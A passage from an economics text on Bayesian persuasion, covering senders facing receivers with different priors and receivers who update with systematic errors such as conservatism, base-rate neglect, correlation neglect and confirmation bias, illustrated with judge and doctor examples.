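| Politician's prior | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

The bureaucrat is more optimistic than the politician, who expects full disclosure to reduce effort from 1.7 to 1.1. Yet the politician can gain by revealing only whether the benefit is 1.5. Effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to about 1.83 if it is not. The politician gives a probability of 0.9 to the benefit not being 1.5, and so expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat gives this a probability of only 0.6, and so expects average effort to stay at 1.7. Alonso and Câmara prove that a sender can gain in this way for almost every pair of priors if there are three or more states, the receiver's action is the expected state, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action and always responds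 to it.

### When the receiver makes systematic errors

To the sender, a receiver with a different prior seems to update incorrectly. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extend the same method to receivers who actually do update incorrectly. They assume that when the correct posterior is $\nu$, the receiver believes $D(\nu)$, where $D$ is a *distortion function*. The sender updates correctly and can still produce any Bayes-plausible distribution of $\nu$. If $\hat v(\nu, \mu)$ is the sender's payoff when the correct posterior is $\nu$ and the receiver believes $\mu$, the sender's highest expected payoff is the concave closure of $\hat v(\nu, D(\nu))$ at the prior.

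For the judge with a prior of 0.3 who convicts at 0.5, two common errors have opposite effects:

| How the judge updates | Correct posterior needed for a conviction | Highest conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| By Bayes's rule | 0.5 | 60% |
| Moves only halfway from the prior | 0.7 | 43% |
| Uses the square root of the prior odds | 0.396 | 76% |

The second judge is a *conservative* updater, like the doctor at the start of this section. The third judge shows *base-rate neglect* and gives too little weight to how rare guilt is. Which error helps a sender depends on the problem. De Clippel and Zhang prove that if two updating rules have different, invertible distortion functions, neither is better for the sender under all payoffs.

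The sender also has to distinguish silence from an uninformative message. A meaningless report would raise the third judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.396, because it prompts the judge to update and therefore underweight the prior. If the standard of proof were 0.35, the judge would convict every defendant after such a report and none if the prosecutor stayed silent.

Some familiar results need stronger assumptions. With a Bayesian receiver, the sender can replace each signal with a recommendation of the action it leads to. With a distorted receiver and three or more states, merging two signals that lead to the same action may produce a belief at which the receiver prefers a different action. This cannot happen if $D$ maps straight lines of beliefs to straight lines, as it does for conservative updaters and for Bayesians with a different prior. Even when recommendations fail, the sender never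 needs more messages than there are states. The methods for posterior means carry over if $D$ is affine, meaning that it preserves weighted averages.

The approach requires the receiver's belief to depend only on the correct posterior. De Clippel and Zhang show that a distortion function exists exactly when the receiver's belief after a signal depends only on the relative likelihood of that signal in each state. The belief must not depend on what other signals the test could have produced or on how the sender presents the result.

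People who ignore correlation between signals fail this condition. Suppose the doctor hears about the same positive test from two colleagues and treats the reports as two independent tests. The doctor's belief rises to 0.873, whereas one report would have raised it to 0.632. The correct posterior is 0.632 in both cases, so no function $D$ can give both beliefs. A sender who can repeat and correlate messages has far more power over such a receiver, and can sometimes come close to choosing the receiver's action in every state.

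The method also fails for Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's model of confirmation bias, in which people sometimes misread evidence against their view as evidence for it. The same signal can then lead to either of two beliefs, so the correct posterior again does not determine the receiver's belief.
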